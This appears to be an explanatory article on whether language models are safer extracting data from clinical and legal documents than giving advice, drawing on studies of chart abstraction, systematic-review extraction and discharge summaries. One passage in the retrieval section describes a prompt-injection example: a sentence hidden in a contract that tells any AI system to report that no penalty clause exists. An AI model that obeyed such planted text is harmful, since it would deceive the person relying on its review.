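# Are Language Models Safer as Extractors than as Advisors?

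## What separates extraction from advice, and how their errors can be compared

Hospitals, law firms and public agencies often give a language model a document along with a request. Extraction means returning something the document already contains, such as the dose of a drug or the end date of a contract, as quoted text or values in fixed fields. Advice means recommending what someone should do, such as raise the dose, refuse the clause or send the patient home, and the facts in the document do not settle that by themselves. Summarization, which condenses a document in new words, lies somewhere between the two.

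People often assume that extraction is safer than advice because a model that only returns what is on the page has little room to invent a treatment, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the page. But this protects patients only if someone does check, and an error too small to worry about once may matter when it happens hundreds of times. Testing the assumption requires a clear idea of what a model adds to its source in each kind of work, and a way to measure a wrong laboratory value and a wrong treatment plan on the same scale.

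### One note, four outputs

Here is an invented note from a clinic:

> Woman, 72. Knee pain for three weeks, taking ibuprofen 400 mg three times a day. Lisinopril 20 mg daily for blood pressure. Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL today, 1.0 in March. No leg swelling. Penicillin: rash as a child.

Creatinine is a waste product in the blood, and a rise usually means the kidneys are filtering less well. Ibuprofen can cause such a rise, more so in someone who also takes lisinopril. Neither fact is in the note.

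Suppose a doctor asks the model to copy the line about kidney function from the note. It returns "Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL today, 1.0 in March." Every word comes from the note, but the model still selected the line and where to start and stop. If it had stopped after "today", the copy would be accurate but leave out the rise since March. If the note says "No leg swelling" and the model copies only "leg swelling", the copy matches the note's wording but means the opposite.

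Next, the doctor gives the model a form. Filling in "Current creatinine: 1.6" is little more than copying. "Takes an anti-inflammatory drug: yes" requires knowing that ibuprofen is one, since the note never uses that term. "Date of test" requires converting "today" into a calendar date. "Drug allergies: penicillin" reduces a childhood rash, which may or may not have been a true allergy, to a single word. The note doesn't establish whether the patient has "chronic kidney disease", because two readings are compatible with a recent and temporary problem. The model should abstain there, meaning decline to answer or leave the field empty, but it can't if the form accepts only yes or no.

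A summary might read, "72-year-old on lisinopril, taking ibuprofen for knee pain, whose kidney function has worsened since March." Here the model has chosen what to keep and how to phrase it. "Has worsened" is a fair interpretation of two numbers. If the model had written that ibuprofen damaged her kidneys, that would be a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support, even though it may well be true. A creatinine of 1.9 would be an inaccuracy, because it contradicts the source. The summary also leaves out the penicillin line. If the next reader is about to prescribe an antibiotic, this is an error of omission, which means leaving out a fact or an action that mattered. An error of commission is stating something false or recommending something inappropriate.

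Finally the doctor asks what to do, and the model answers, "Stop ibuprofen and repeat the creatinine within a week." The model has added general medical knowledge, a guess about the cause, a judgement that the kidneys matter more than the knee for now, and a deadline, none of which is in the note. Another competent doctor might agree with every fact in the note but also pause the lisinopril, or repeat the test in two days.

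EU and US law already treat extraction and advice differently. The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for listed sensitive uses such as deciding on public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not profile people if, among other grounds, it performs only a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 6 in July but left that exemption unchanged. The duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text from May. The draft counts turning unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task, but not ranking the data or labelling them "useful". It also treats a system that makes a specific recommendation on a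 case as more than preparatory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws its line closer to advice. Under its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that offers a health professional a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, can stay outside the rules for medical devices, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for the options and the software does not analyze medical images or signals. Software that gives a specific directive falls under the rules, although the FDA does not intend to enforce them where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software that advises patients directly is also a device.

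Labels are a poor guide to where an output falls on this range, which depends on how much the answer requires beyond the source. The FDA guidance has a group of exempt examples called "patient data reports and summaries", which includes software that recommends assessments, such as a pain assessment, before a patient leaves hospital. In the terms used here, that is advice. Forms can hide advice too. If a form has the field "safe to continue ibuprofen: yes/no", a model that fills it in is making a treatment decision, even though the answer is one word.

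### Checking against a page and checking against the world

Suppose the laboratory measured 1.5 in March but somebody typed 1.0 into the note. A model that extracts 1.0 has done its job exactly, even though the value is false. Its output is faithful but not correct. Faithfulness is agreement between the output and the supplied source, whether or not the source is true. Correctness is agreement with the facts, or with what competent experts would judge right.

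An extraction can also be correct but unfaithful to its source. If the note had contained "ibuprofen 4000 mg three times a day", a model that wrote 400 without flagging the change would probably be correct. A doctor who wants to know what the patient takes might welcome the correction, but a pharmacist auditing the clinic's records for typing errors would want the 4000. High faithfulness scores call for caution because a model can earn a perfect one while copying other people's mistakes into a database.

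Faithfulness has the practical advantage of being easy to check. Someone who has both the note and the form can compare the two creatinine values in a few seconds, without being a kidney specialist. To check many outputs, researchers score the model against a reference standard, a set of answers usually made by human experts. For lists of items, they often report precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model returned. The note above contains two current drugs. A model that lists ibuprofen, lisinopril and penicillin has a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. One that lists only lisinopril has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

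Those two measures differ in how much work they take. A checker needs one line of the note to see that penicillin does not belong on the list, but has to read the whole note to see that ibuprofen is missing. With a hospital chart of several hundred pages, that reading is the work the model was meant to save. Checking an extraction against its source is therefore much easier for wrong values than for missing ones.

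A recommendation cannot be checked against a line in the note. One way to judge it is to ask experts. If they disagree, the test's designer must choose a reference standard, which could be the majority view, a list of acceptable actions, or the opinion of one senior doctor. Each standard rejects some reasonable advice or accepts some poor advice. The other way is to wait for the outcome, but a single outcome is weak evidence. If the creatinine falls after the patient stops ibuprofen, it might have fallen anyway, and plenty of patients get better after bad advice. Learning from outcomes takes many patients and a comparison group that did not get the advice, and by the time the results are in, the clinic may have replaced the model.

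Readers can still quickly check part of a recommendation against the source. If the model advised continuing ibuprofen because it misread 1.6 as 1.0, a reader can find the mistake by looking at the note. The FDA guidance supports this kind of check by recommending that software identify its inputs, describe the evidence behind its recommendations in plain language, and flag missing or unexpected data, so that a professional can retrace the reasoning. This helps readers check the premises, but weighing relief for the knee against harm to the kidneys still takes judgement, and a reader who lacks the expertise to make that judgement can't get it from the text.

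All of this assumes that the model has the right document. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and gives the model the documents that look relevant before it answers. If the search returns an outdated guideline, the model can quote it perfectly and still mislead. Documents can also contain prompt injection, text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, someone could hide a sentence in a contract telling any AI system to report that the contract has no penalty clause. A person checking the contract can catch the false report only by finding the clause that the model left out.

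### Why published error rates do not line up

Even when two groups of researchers define an error the same way, their error rates may differ substantially because they use different denominators. Some calculate the rate per sentence, others per summary, per form field, or per case put to the model.

Take a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences, the figure from Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, who had models summarize medical consultations. The chance that a given sentence is free of hallucination is then 0.9853. If errors are independent, the chance that all 30 sentences of a note are free of them is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 30 times, about 0.64. So the chance of at least one hallucination is

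1 − 0.9853^30 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. One researcher could truthfully report an error rate of 1.47% and another a rate of 36%, from the same model and the same notes. Length matters as well: at the same rate per sentence, 14% of ten-sentence notes would contain a hallucination, and 77% of notes with a hundred sentences.

That calculation assumes that errors occur independently, which is probably wrong. A muddled consultation or a bad recording is likely to produce several errors in one note and none in the next. However the errors are distributed, a 30-sentence note contains 0.44 hallucinations on average (30 × 0.0147). If no note had more than one, 44% of notes would be affected. If every sentence in an affected note were hallucinated, only 1.47% of notes would be. The true share lies somewhere between, and finding it requires researchers to report how the errors were distributed across notes as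 well as the sentence rate.

Forms have the same problem. If a model gets 2% of fields wrong and fills in 20 fields per patient, about 33% of patients end up with at least one wrong field, again assuming independence. A model that gives one recommendation per patient and gets 10% of them wrong has five times the extraction model's error rate per item, but it makes errors for less than a third as many patients. Both comparisons are accurate, so a vendor could report whichever one favors its product.

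Accuracy on extracted fields can also be misleadingly high. If 5 patients in 100 have a drug allergy, a model that writes "none" for everybody is right 95% of the time but finds no allergies. A prescribing doctor would care about its recall, which is zero. Scores for advice depend on the scoring method too, because a single case may call for a dozen decisions. A researcher can score each decision separately, fail the whole case for one bad decision, or count only errors serious enough to hurt someone.

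Definitions of error vary too. Some researchers use "hallucination" for anything the source does not support, others include contradictions, and many leave omissions out of the main figure they report. Directly comparing a published percentage for extraction with one for advice is therefore nearly meaningless. A useful comparison would first express both error rates in a common unit, such as errors per patient or per year of use, and then account for what the errors lead to.

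### Expected harm

An error does damage only if nobody catches it and somebody relies on it. That suggests a simple measure:

expected harm = units produced × chance of error × chance that it is missed × chance that someone acts on it × severity

Units are the items the model produces, such as fields or recommendations. Each chance is conditional on the step before, so the chance of action is the chance that someone acts on an error that nobody noticed. Severity is how much harm an error could do if someone acted on it. The scale is arbitrary and only ratios matter, so an error of severity 2 is twice as bad as one of severity 1.

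Suppose a clinic uses a model to fill 20 fields and make one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients. Every input in this table is invented.

| | Units | Wrong | Missed | Acted on | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 20,000 | 2% | 50% | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| Advice | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| Extraction with less checking and more reliance | 20,000 | 2% | 90% | 25% | 1 | 90 |

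In the top row, the model gets 400 fields wrong. Staff miss 200 of those errors, and someone acts on 10 of the 200. In the advice row, the model makes 100 bad recommendations. Doctors miss 50 of them, and 25 of those change a patient's care, each with twice the severity of an extraction error that someone acts on. Advice is therefore five times as harmful in total, roughly as people usually assume.

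The bottom row has the same model with the same 2% error rate, and only the behaviour of the people and software around it has changed. Staff now miss 360 of the 400 errors and someone acts on 90 of those, which makes extraction the more harmful use. A small change from the starting case is enough to make the two uses equally harmful. If staff still miss half the errors, this happens once people act on a quarter of the errors they miss.

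A clinic might drift from the top row towards the bottom one through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When fields are right 98 times in 100, people have little reason to keep checking them. According to the FDA guidance, this bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and it grows when a decision is urgent. In the formula, "acts on it" therefore has to cover relying on missing information, as when a doctor sees an empty allergy field and prescribes penicillin.

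The other reason is that other systems usually go on to use extracted data. A creatinine value in a database may feed a dosing calculator or a second model that drafts the treatment plan, which will then almost certainly use the value even if it is wrong. The European Commission's draft guidelines account for this kind of reuse. A module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption when it forms part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision.

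U.S. regulators are considering factors close to the later terms of the formula. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's approach of sorting devices by how independently they act and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The second criterion is severity. The first affects two terms, since a device that acts alone leaves no one to catch the error or decide against acting on it. Neither criterion includes volume, which is the reason extraction does more total harm in the bottom row. Per item, advice is still about eleven times as harmful there (0.05 against 0.0045). A doctor looking at one output should therefore worry more about a recommendation than an extraction, but a manager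 deciding whether to run the form-filler on every patient needs to know the total harm.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when staff miss serious errors more often than trivial ones. Suppose 40 of the 400 wrong fields are serious, with severity 10, and the other 360 are harmless. Average severity is still 1. If staff catch half the errors at random, expected harm is 10, as in the top row. But if the half they miss includes all 40 serious ones, perhaps because a plausible wrong dose is harder to spot than a garbled name, expected harm doubles to 40 × 5% × 10 = 20, even though the error rate, miss rate and average severity are unchanged. Where the data allow it, the harm from serious and trivial errors should be calculated separately.

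The formula leaves out the model's benefits and the errors people make when they fill in forms or choose treatments without it. A clinic deciding whether to use a model at all would have to do the same calculation for its staff working alone. Harm alone is enough for a first ranking of extraction against advice, though a benchmark score provides only one of the formula's five numbers, the chance of error.

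## Filling database fields from clinical notes

Hospitals and research groups keep databases of patients with a particular disease. Usually a nurse, a junior doctor or a student reads each patient's notes and enters details such as the tumour stage, the date of diagnosis and whether the patient smokes. This job, called chart abstraction, is about as close to pure extraction as medical work comes. Researchers can also measure a model's error rate fairly easily, because people have already filled in thousands of these forms by hand.

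### From note to field

Each field has a definition that gives its meaning and the values the database accepts. The model receives the definition and the notes, looks for evidence, and converts what it finds into an accepted value. For example, "gave up cigarettes in 2015" becomes "former smoker". If the model finds nothing, it should enter "unknown" or leave the field empty. A program then compares each value with the one a human abstractor entered.

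In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in up to 61 fields per patient from the clinical notes of 100 prostate cancer patients at a German university hospital. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 that a hospital can run on its own computers. The prompt included five worked examples and a default value to enter when the notes held no answer. The model answered five times per note, and the researchers used the majority answer. They developed the prompt on 90 patients and tested it on the other ten, where 83.8% of values matched the human reference. For the 90 development patients, 83.6% matched.

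That percentage mixes several outcomes. On the ten test patients they divided like this:

| Human reference | Model | Share of values |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Same value | 79.0% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% |
| A value | Different value | 8.6% |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% |
| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% |
| Empty | A value | 2.5% |

When the model failed to match a value in the reference, it entered a different value about four times as often as "unknown". A wrong value is worse than "unknown" because a plausible date gives the next reader less reason to check the notes.

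Results also varied widely by field. Among the 90 development patients, the planned start date of treatment matched 98% of the time, while the date of the three-month ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, matched 17% of the time. The date of diagnosis matched for only five of the ten test patients. Some notes gave several diagnosis dates, or just a month and a year, and the researchers suspect that different readers take dates from different parts of a note. A bigger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did not improve the results, partly because it filled in more fields that the reference left empty. It matched 80.0% of the test values.

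### Errors in the human answers

When a model fills in a field that was empty in the database, it may have invented the value or found one that a human missed. Nachbar and colleagues went back to the notes for 24 development patients whose baseline ECOG date was empty in the database, and found a date in 23 cases. According to their case-by-case table, the model gave the right date in 14 of these, so 14 of the 24 "errors" were correct answers. The model got the date wrong for the other nine patients whose notes had one.

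For the ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the routine human entries and had to change about 7.5% of them. The model matched 83.8% of the corrected entries, so its mismatch rate of 16.2% was roughly double that of the staff. The comparison probably makes the staff look slightly better than they were, because the physicist started from their entries and had no reason to change borderline ones. Ten patients is also a very small sample. For the 90 development patients, the researchers only spot-checked the reference entries, so some of the 16.4% of mismatches there must be human mistakes.

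*Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, a 2026 study that compared models with a cancer registry, had the same problem. Many of the disagreements came from faulty registry labels or missing documents rather than clear model errors. An imperfect reference can also inflate a model's score. If the abstractor and the model misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the scoring program records a match.

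### Fields that hide a decision

Correcting the reference works for a date of birth, but less well for fields where two careful doctors could enter different values from the same notes.

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, rebuilt part of a database at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, lasts for decades, and the median patient had 269 notes. A language model read the notes in batches and returned each value with a supporting quotation and the note's number. When batches gave different answers, a program chose between them using rules the researchers had written in advance. Measured against one clinician's reading of 38 charts, MedGemma 3 27B, a medical model from Google, was 69.3% accurate across 12 fields,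 and Llama 3.3 70B was 59.4% accurate.

Both models always left the same three of the 12 fields blank, and the researchers scored those as zero. On the other nine, MedGemma averaged 92% and Llama 79%. The headline figure therefore reflects good performance on most fields and complete failure on a few, rather than an error rate of three in ten on every field.

Neuse and colleagues are inconsistent about which fields those were. In their text, they list disease behaviour, disease location and family history of cancer, and say that the first two need clinical judgement and that the third may be scattered across many notes. Their results table instead shows personal cancer history as the third unfilled field and gives MedGemma 68% on disease behaviour. The reported averages match the table. By the table's figures, disease behaviour was still MedGemma's lowest score among the fields it filled,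 and smoking history was its highest, at 100%.

Smoking history is easy to extract because somebody has usually asked the patient and written down the answer. "Disease behaviour" in Crohn's disease is harder. This field records whether the disease has only inflamed the bowel, has narrowed it, or has tunnelled through its wall. Filling it in from raw notes is close to making a diagnosis, because an abstractor has to read scans and operation reports and decide whether a slight narrowing or an abscess from ten years ago counts.

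Another field in the same database, the Montreal classification, supports this reading. It is a short code that gastroenterologists use to record a patient's age at diagnosis and the location and behaviour of the disease. MedGemma was 95% accurate on it, probably because a specialist had already made the judgement and written "L3 B2" in a note, so the model only had to copy the code. Anyone using the finished database would have to open the quotation to tell whether a specialist or the model had classified the disease's behaviour.

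Four clinicians who filled in fields by hand also had difficulty with these charts, matching the reference 68% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 70% of the time. Correcting MedGemma's output instead raised the clinicians' accuracy to 89% and cut their median time per patient from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes, although they couldn't see any value the model had missed. These percentages come from a different selection of fields than the 69.3%, so they aren't evidence that the model alone was as good as a clinician.

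The Mount Sinai database tracks bowel cancer risk, and one field records the type of dysplasia (abnormal cells that may turn into cancer). For this field, MedGemma's accuracy was 95%, but its recall was 62%.

The largest comparison of models on this kind of work has the same gap between accuracy and recall. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, gave 46 models 380 notes from two US institutions and asked, for each of 29 conditions, whether the patient had it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

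F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 72.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed at 72.2%, with a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 66.7%. The paper appeared in November 2026, but its newest models are from the generation of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

Only 15% of the note-and-condition pairs were positive, so accuracy is misleadingly high here, as in the drug-allergy example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 92%, but also about 1.5 missed conditions and 0.8 wrongly added ones in the average note.

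Performance varied by condition. For high blood pressure, the GPT and Claude models had an F1 of about 93%, and for HIV they matched the reference perfectly, though there were only 12 positive cases. For drug abuse, their F1 was about 77%, while the average open model's was less than 20%. Some conditions had to be inferred from a medication or a laboratory result. The prompt also didn't specify whether past conditions counted, so the models had to decide. The reference labels also depended on individual judgment. A medical student labelled the notes from one institution, and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other. A senior radiologist spot-checked their work, but no two people labelled the same notes, so we don't know how often two humans would have agreed.

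### Wrong side, wrong vessel

An error rate doesn't measure how serious each error is, and in some notes one wrong word can be very serious. In a thrombectomy, a doctor treats a stroke by passing a catheter into a blocked brain artery and pulling out the clot. The report records the artery, the side, the number of attempts and how well blood flowed afterwards.

In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,900 of these reports from a Berlin hospital and had them write the closing summary for another 100. Writing summaries gave the models more freedom than filling in a form would. Two radiologists examined the output of the best four models, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, BioMistral and Gemma 2. All four were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to save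 memory.

Between 23% and 25% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Of these hallucinations, 44.7% gave the wrong side and 30.7% gave the wrong vessel or vessel segment. In one case, the report described a bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself, but all four models left it out and wrote that there had been no complications. Eminovic and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unnecessary imaging or an intervention at the wrong site, and could add false data to stroke registries if hospitals used the same models to fill them in.

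Larger models filling in a form did far better on the same kind of report. Lehnen, Kürsch and colleagues (2025), in *Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data*, defined 28 fields, each with a list of permitted values or a fixed format. On 100 reports from their own hospital, GPT-4 got 94.0% of fields right and Llama 3.1 405B got 93.5%. GPT-4 named the correct side in 98 reports and Llama in 97. Both were less accurate on the location of the blockage, which GPT-4 got right in 87 reports and Llama in 90.

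Model size probably explains only part of the improvement. Llama 3 8B, about as small as the Berlin models, named the correct side in 94 of the 100 reports when filling in a form. The Berlin models were right in 70% to 79% of the summaries that mentioned a side. The hospitals and reports differ, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that a form offering "left", "right" and "not applicable" prevents some errors that models make when writing freely.

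A model can still guess when it fills in a form. Llama 3 8B reported that doctors had given aspirin in more than 90% of the procedures, when they had done so in 9%. Lehnen and colleagues suspect that small models relied on how common the drug is in general. Llama's overall accuracy also fell from 82.6% to 69.8% on 30 reports from a second hospital, and it named the correct side in only 73% of them. GPT-4's overall accuracy fell only to 90.5%, but it got the number of attempts right in fewer than half of those reports. Tests at a second hospital are rare in this field. *Systematic Review of Large Language Models and Natural Language Processing*, which covered 65 studies of stroke care, found that 94% had no external validation.

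When reports follow a fixed template, older rule-based software can do some of the extraction. In *Who labels best?*, a 2026 study of CT reports on blood clots in the lung, language models equalled or beat hand-written rules, but a workflow that combined the two, applying the rules first, did best.

In the newest stroke study, *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 sorted short free-text entries in the German Stroke Registry into 89 categories. On 300 entries set aside for testing, its F1 was 96.5%, compared with 90.5% for Qwen 3.5 27B running on local computers. Two clinicians labelled each entry independently, but they saw GPT-5.4's labels before agreeing on a final answer, which may have biased the reference towards the model's answers. In an earlier round, GPT-5.4 scored 88.3% against the initial reference and 92.4% after a senior doctor had reviewed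 that reference with model labels in view.

The Stroke Registry also has tick-boxes for common complications. For the eight complications with a comparable box, the model found 1,345 instances in the free text that were not recorded in the boxes, in addition to the 6,867 that staff had ticked. These counts also involve a hidden decision, because the category "myocardial infarction" included entries that mentioned only a raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that has other causes. Asperger and colleagues therefore caution against reading their counts as confirmed diagnoses.

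### Major and minor errors in systematic reviews

Overall accuracy on a stroke form treats recording the stroke on the wrong side the same as any other error. Researchers who prepare systematic reviews have graded the errors instead of counting them all equally. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question. Reviewers copy details and results from each published paper into tables, and a meta-analysis may then pool the numbers. Papers are tidier than clinical notes, but the extraction is much the same.

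Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two extraction methods side by side within six real reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one, a person extracted the data and a second person checked it. In the other, Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person checked it. Adjudicators who did not know which method produced each answer settled the differences. Gartlehner's talk about the project, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (2024), defines a major error as one that significantly compromises the data and could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected.

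| | Claude, then human check | Human, then human check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The method with Claude was at least as good as the two-person teams, and it saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Even after a human check, an error rate of 2.5% across about 148 items means nearly four major errors per study, about as many as the two-person teams made. The trial used models that are now old, and it tested replacing only one of two people, so it doesn't show how the model would do unsupervised. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol from June, describes a similar comparison planned on 100 trials in children with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison will also test whether the model can find its own mistakes.

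Gartlehner's talk also describes a pilot in which Claude 2 worked alone on ten drug trials and got 96.3% of 160 items right. It made one major error, giving a wrong dose and inventing data for a treatment group. The pilot also found 21 minor errors in the human reference. One was in a standard deviation, which was 1.1 in one version and 11.1 in the other. This error was minor because the number described how long patients had been ill before the trial. Meta-analyses commonly weight trials in inverse proportion to the variance of their results, so the same slip in a trial's main outcome could multiply its weight by up to about a hundred. When the team repeated the pilot four weeks later, the error rate barely changed, but all but one of the errors fell on different items, so a checker could not have learned from the first run where to look in the second.

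Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested how accurately models extracted data from 36 studies of sepsis and shock without a human check. For background details such as eligibility criteria, the share of error-free items ranged from 82% (GPT-4o) to 92% (Claude 3 Sonnet). For outcomes such as the number of deaths in each group, it ranged from 28% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude 3 Sonnet). Part of this gap comes from the grading, because a background item counted as error-free if about 80% of its content was right, while an outcome had to have the right numbers. The stricter rule makes sense, since a wrong count of deaths goes straight into the pooled result, and Oami and colleagues class it as a major error.

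Most of the outcome errors were missing values. In Claude 3 Sonnet's first run with the standard prompt, these made up 26 of the 31 errors, and two others were fabrications. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same pattern of high precision and poor recall in every model it tested on meta-analysis data, and that prompts written for the particular task raised recall by up to 15%. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, a 2025 test of Claude on randomized trials, the model got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, most of them numbers of participants. About 62% of the errors occurred because the paper only implied the figure and the model failed to work it out.

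## Summarizing hospital charts

A doctor who asks a model for a summary, rather than for the facts listed on a form, lets the model choose which facts to include and how to word them. The best-studied example is the discharge summary, which describes for a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Whoever writes one has to search a record that is about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a development study at five London hospitals.

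### From chart to summary

Suppose a man spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. His chart, which is also invented, has these four entries among 200 others:

> 3 May, emergency department. Short of breath, possible clot in lung. Start heparin.
>
> 4 May, CT report. No clot. Pneumonia on the right. Small nodule on the left, repeat scan in three months.
>
> 4 May, ward. Heparin stopped, continue antibiotics.
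>
> 8 May, ward. No fever. Home today.

Heparin prevents clotting and can cause bleeding. A lung nodule is a small spot that occasionally turns out to be an early cancer.

Before the model can write a summary, software has to retrieve the notes. A long chart may not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so many tools fetch only part of it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early summarizer built with Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, and used at UC San Diego Health. The tool read only discharge summaries, emergency notes and outpatient notes. It ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its input and output together were limited to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. A tool with those rules would retrieve the first entry in this chart but not the CT report.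 It might then write "treated for a possible clot in the lung", which is faithful to the one note it had but would mislead the family doctor.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for its own staff and which can draw on the whole record. Users choose which kinds of data and which dates to load. If the selection is still too long, the software splits it into pieces, processes them in parallel and reassembles the answers. Contradictory notes could then end up in different pieces. Retrieval was also a problem in two pilots in 2024, both of which needed custom software to fetch the right data. About two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only an eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were.

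The model must then select what to include, and even with the whole chart in view, it has to leave out nearly everything. A summary that covers the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the discharge seems complete even if it omits the nodule. Without that finding, the family doctor has no reason to order a scan in August.

Rewriting introduces other errors. A summary turns "possible clot" into "clot", or implies that the heparin was given after the scan when it was given before. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how three hospitals in Taiwan used Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft nurses' handover notes. The model produced an average temperature that nobody had documented, and the developers then stopped using it for vital signs.

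A summary can also include advice. The model might end it with "continue heparin and see a lung specialist", a treatment plan that no doctor wrote, in the same paragraph as facts from the chart.

### Checking one claim at a time

To measure these errors, researchers split a summary into single claims and compare each one with the record. For the sentence "He received heparin from 3 to 5 May for a clot in the lung," they would check the drug, the dates and the reason for treatment separately.

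| Claim | Chart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He received heparin | "Heparin stopped" implies that he did | Supported |
| It started on 3 May | "Start heparin", 3 May | Supported |
| It ended on 5 May | "Heparin stopped", 4 May | Inaccuracy |
| He had a clot in the lung | "No clot" | Inaccuracy |

Half the claims are wrong, and a doctor can see which words to correct.

Doctors can check a few dozen summaries by hand. For larger numbers, researchers use a second model. Shah and colleagues split both the summary and the chart into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, a coarser unit than a claim. A program converts each piece into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for pieces that have similar meanings. For each summary piece, it then retrieves up to 200 of the closest chart pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether those chart pieces support every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece.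 If they don't, it writes a one- or two-sentence description of the problem. The researchers use a second prompt to sort the problems into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

This kind of checker can count a true statement as a hallucination if the search misses the supporting note. It can also miss an error. If the search finds the emergency note but not the CT report, the checker accepts "possible clot." Limiting each explanation to two sentences may also hide errors in a piece that has several. Shah and colleagues give no figure for how often their checker agreed with doctors.

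A checker of this type will not detect the missing nodule, because it only checks claims that appear in the summary. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* instead scores a summary by whether it contains particular facts. A jury of several models did this about as well as expert physicians. However, the method needs a list of the facts that matter, and making that list is a large part of the work of summarizing.

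### Error rates in two hospital systems

Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat window to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on 9 September 2025. Shah and colleagues ran the checker on 719 summaries from a tenth of the conversations up to 1 December. It found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. About half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the rest must have averaged at least 3.7. At that rate, all the conversations in those twelve weeks would have produced roughly 7,000 summaries with more than 16,000 unsupported claims.

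ChatEHR's instructions tell the model to use only the facts in the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. The model evidently still makes unsupported claims, and more than two-thirds of them contradicted the chart.

The rates had been similar in July 2025, near the end of a smaller pilot, when 447 summaries averaged 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies. The team also reviewed that month's errors by hand and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, or wrongly inferred care plans. For example, a summary might present tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

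Dates seem to cause trouble elsewhere too. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated the correctness of model-written summaries and gave 35 scores of 1 or 2 out of 5. Twenty-six of those scores were for cases that at first looked like errors in dating the days after surgery.

Naming the wrong author of a note seldom hurts anyone, but a reader may act on a summary that wrongly says a patient is under investigation for heart disease. The Stanford checker's second prompt included a harm rating on a five-level scale, from no harm to death, but Shah and colleagues report only the error counts. User feedback doesn't show how harmful the errors are either. Only about 5% of users rate answers, and although 72.6% of the ratings for clinical histories were thumbs-up, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the user compared the summary with the chart.

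ChatEHR has also found information that people missed, a benefit that an error count doesn't measure. In one case, nearly 70 stains of a lymph node biopsy had not identified the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital, and specialists then reached a definitive diagnosis.

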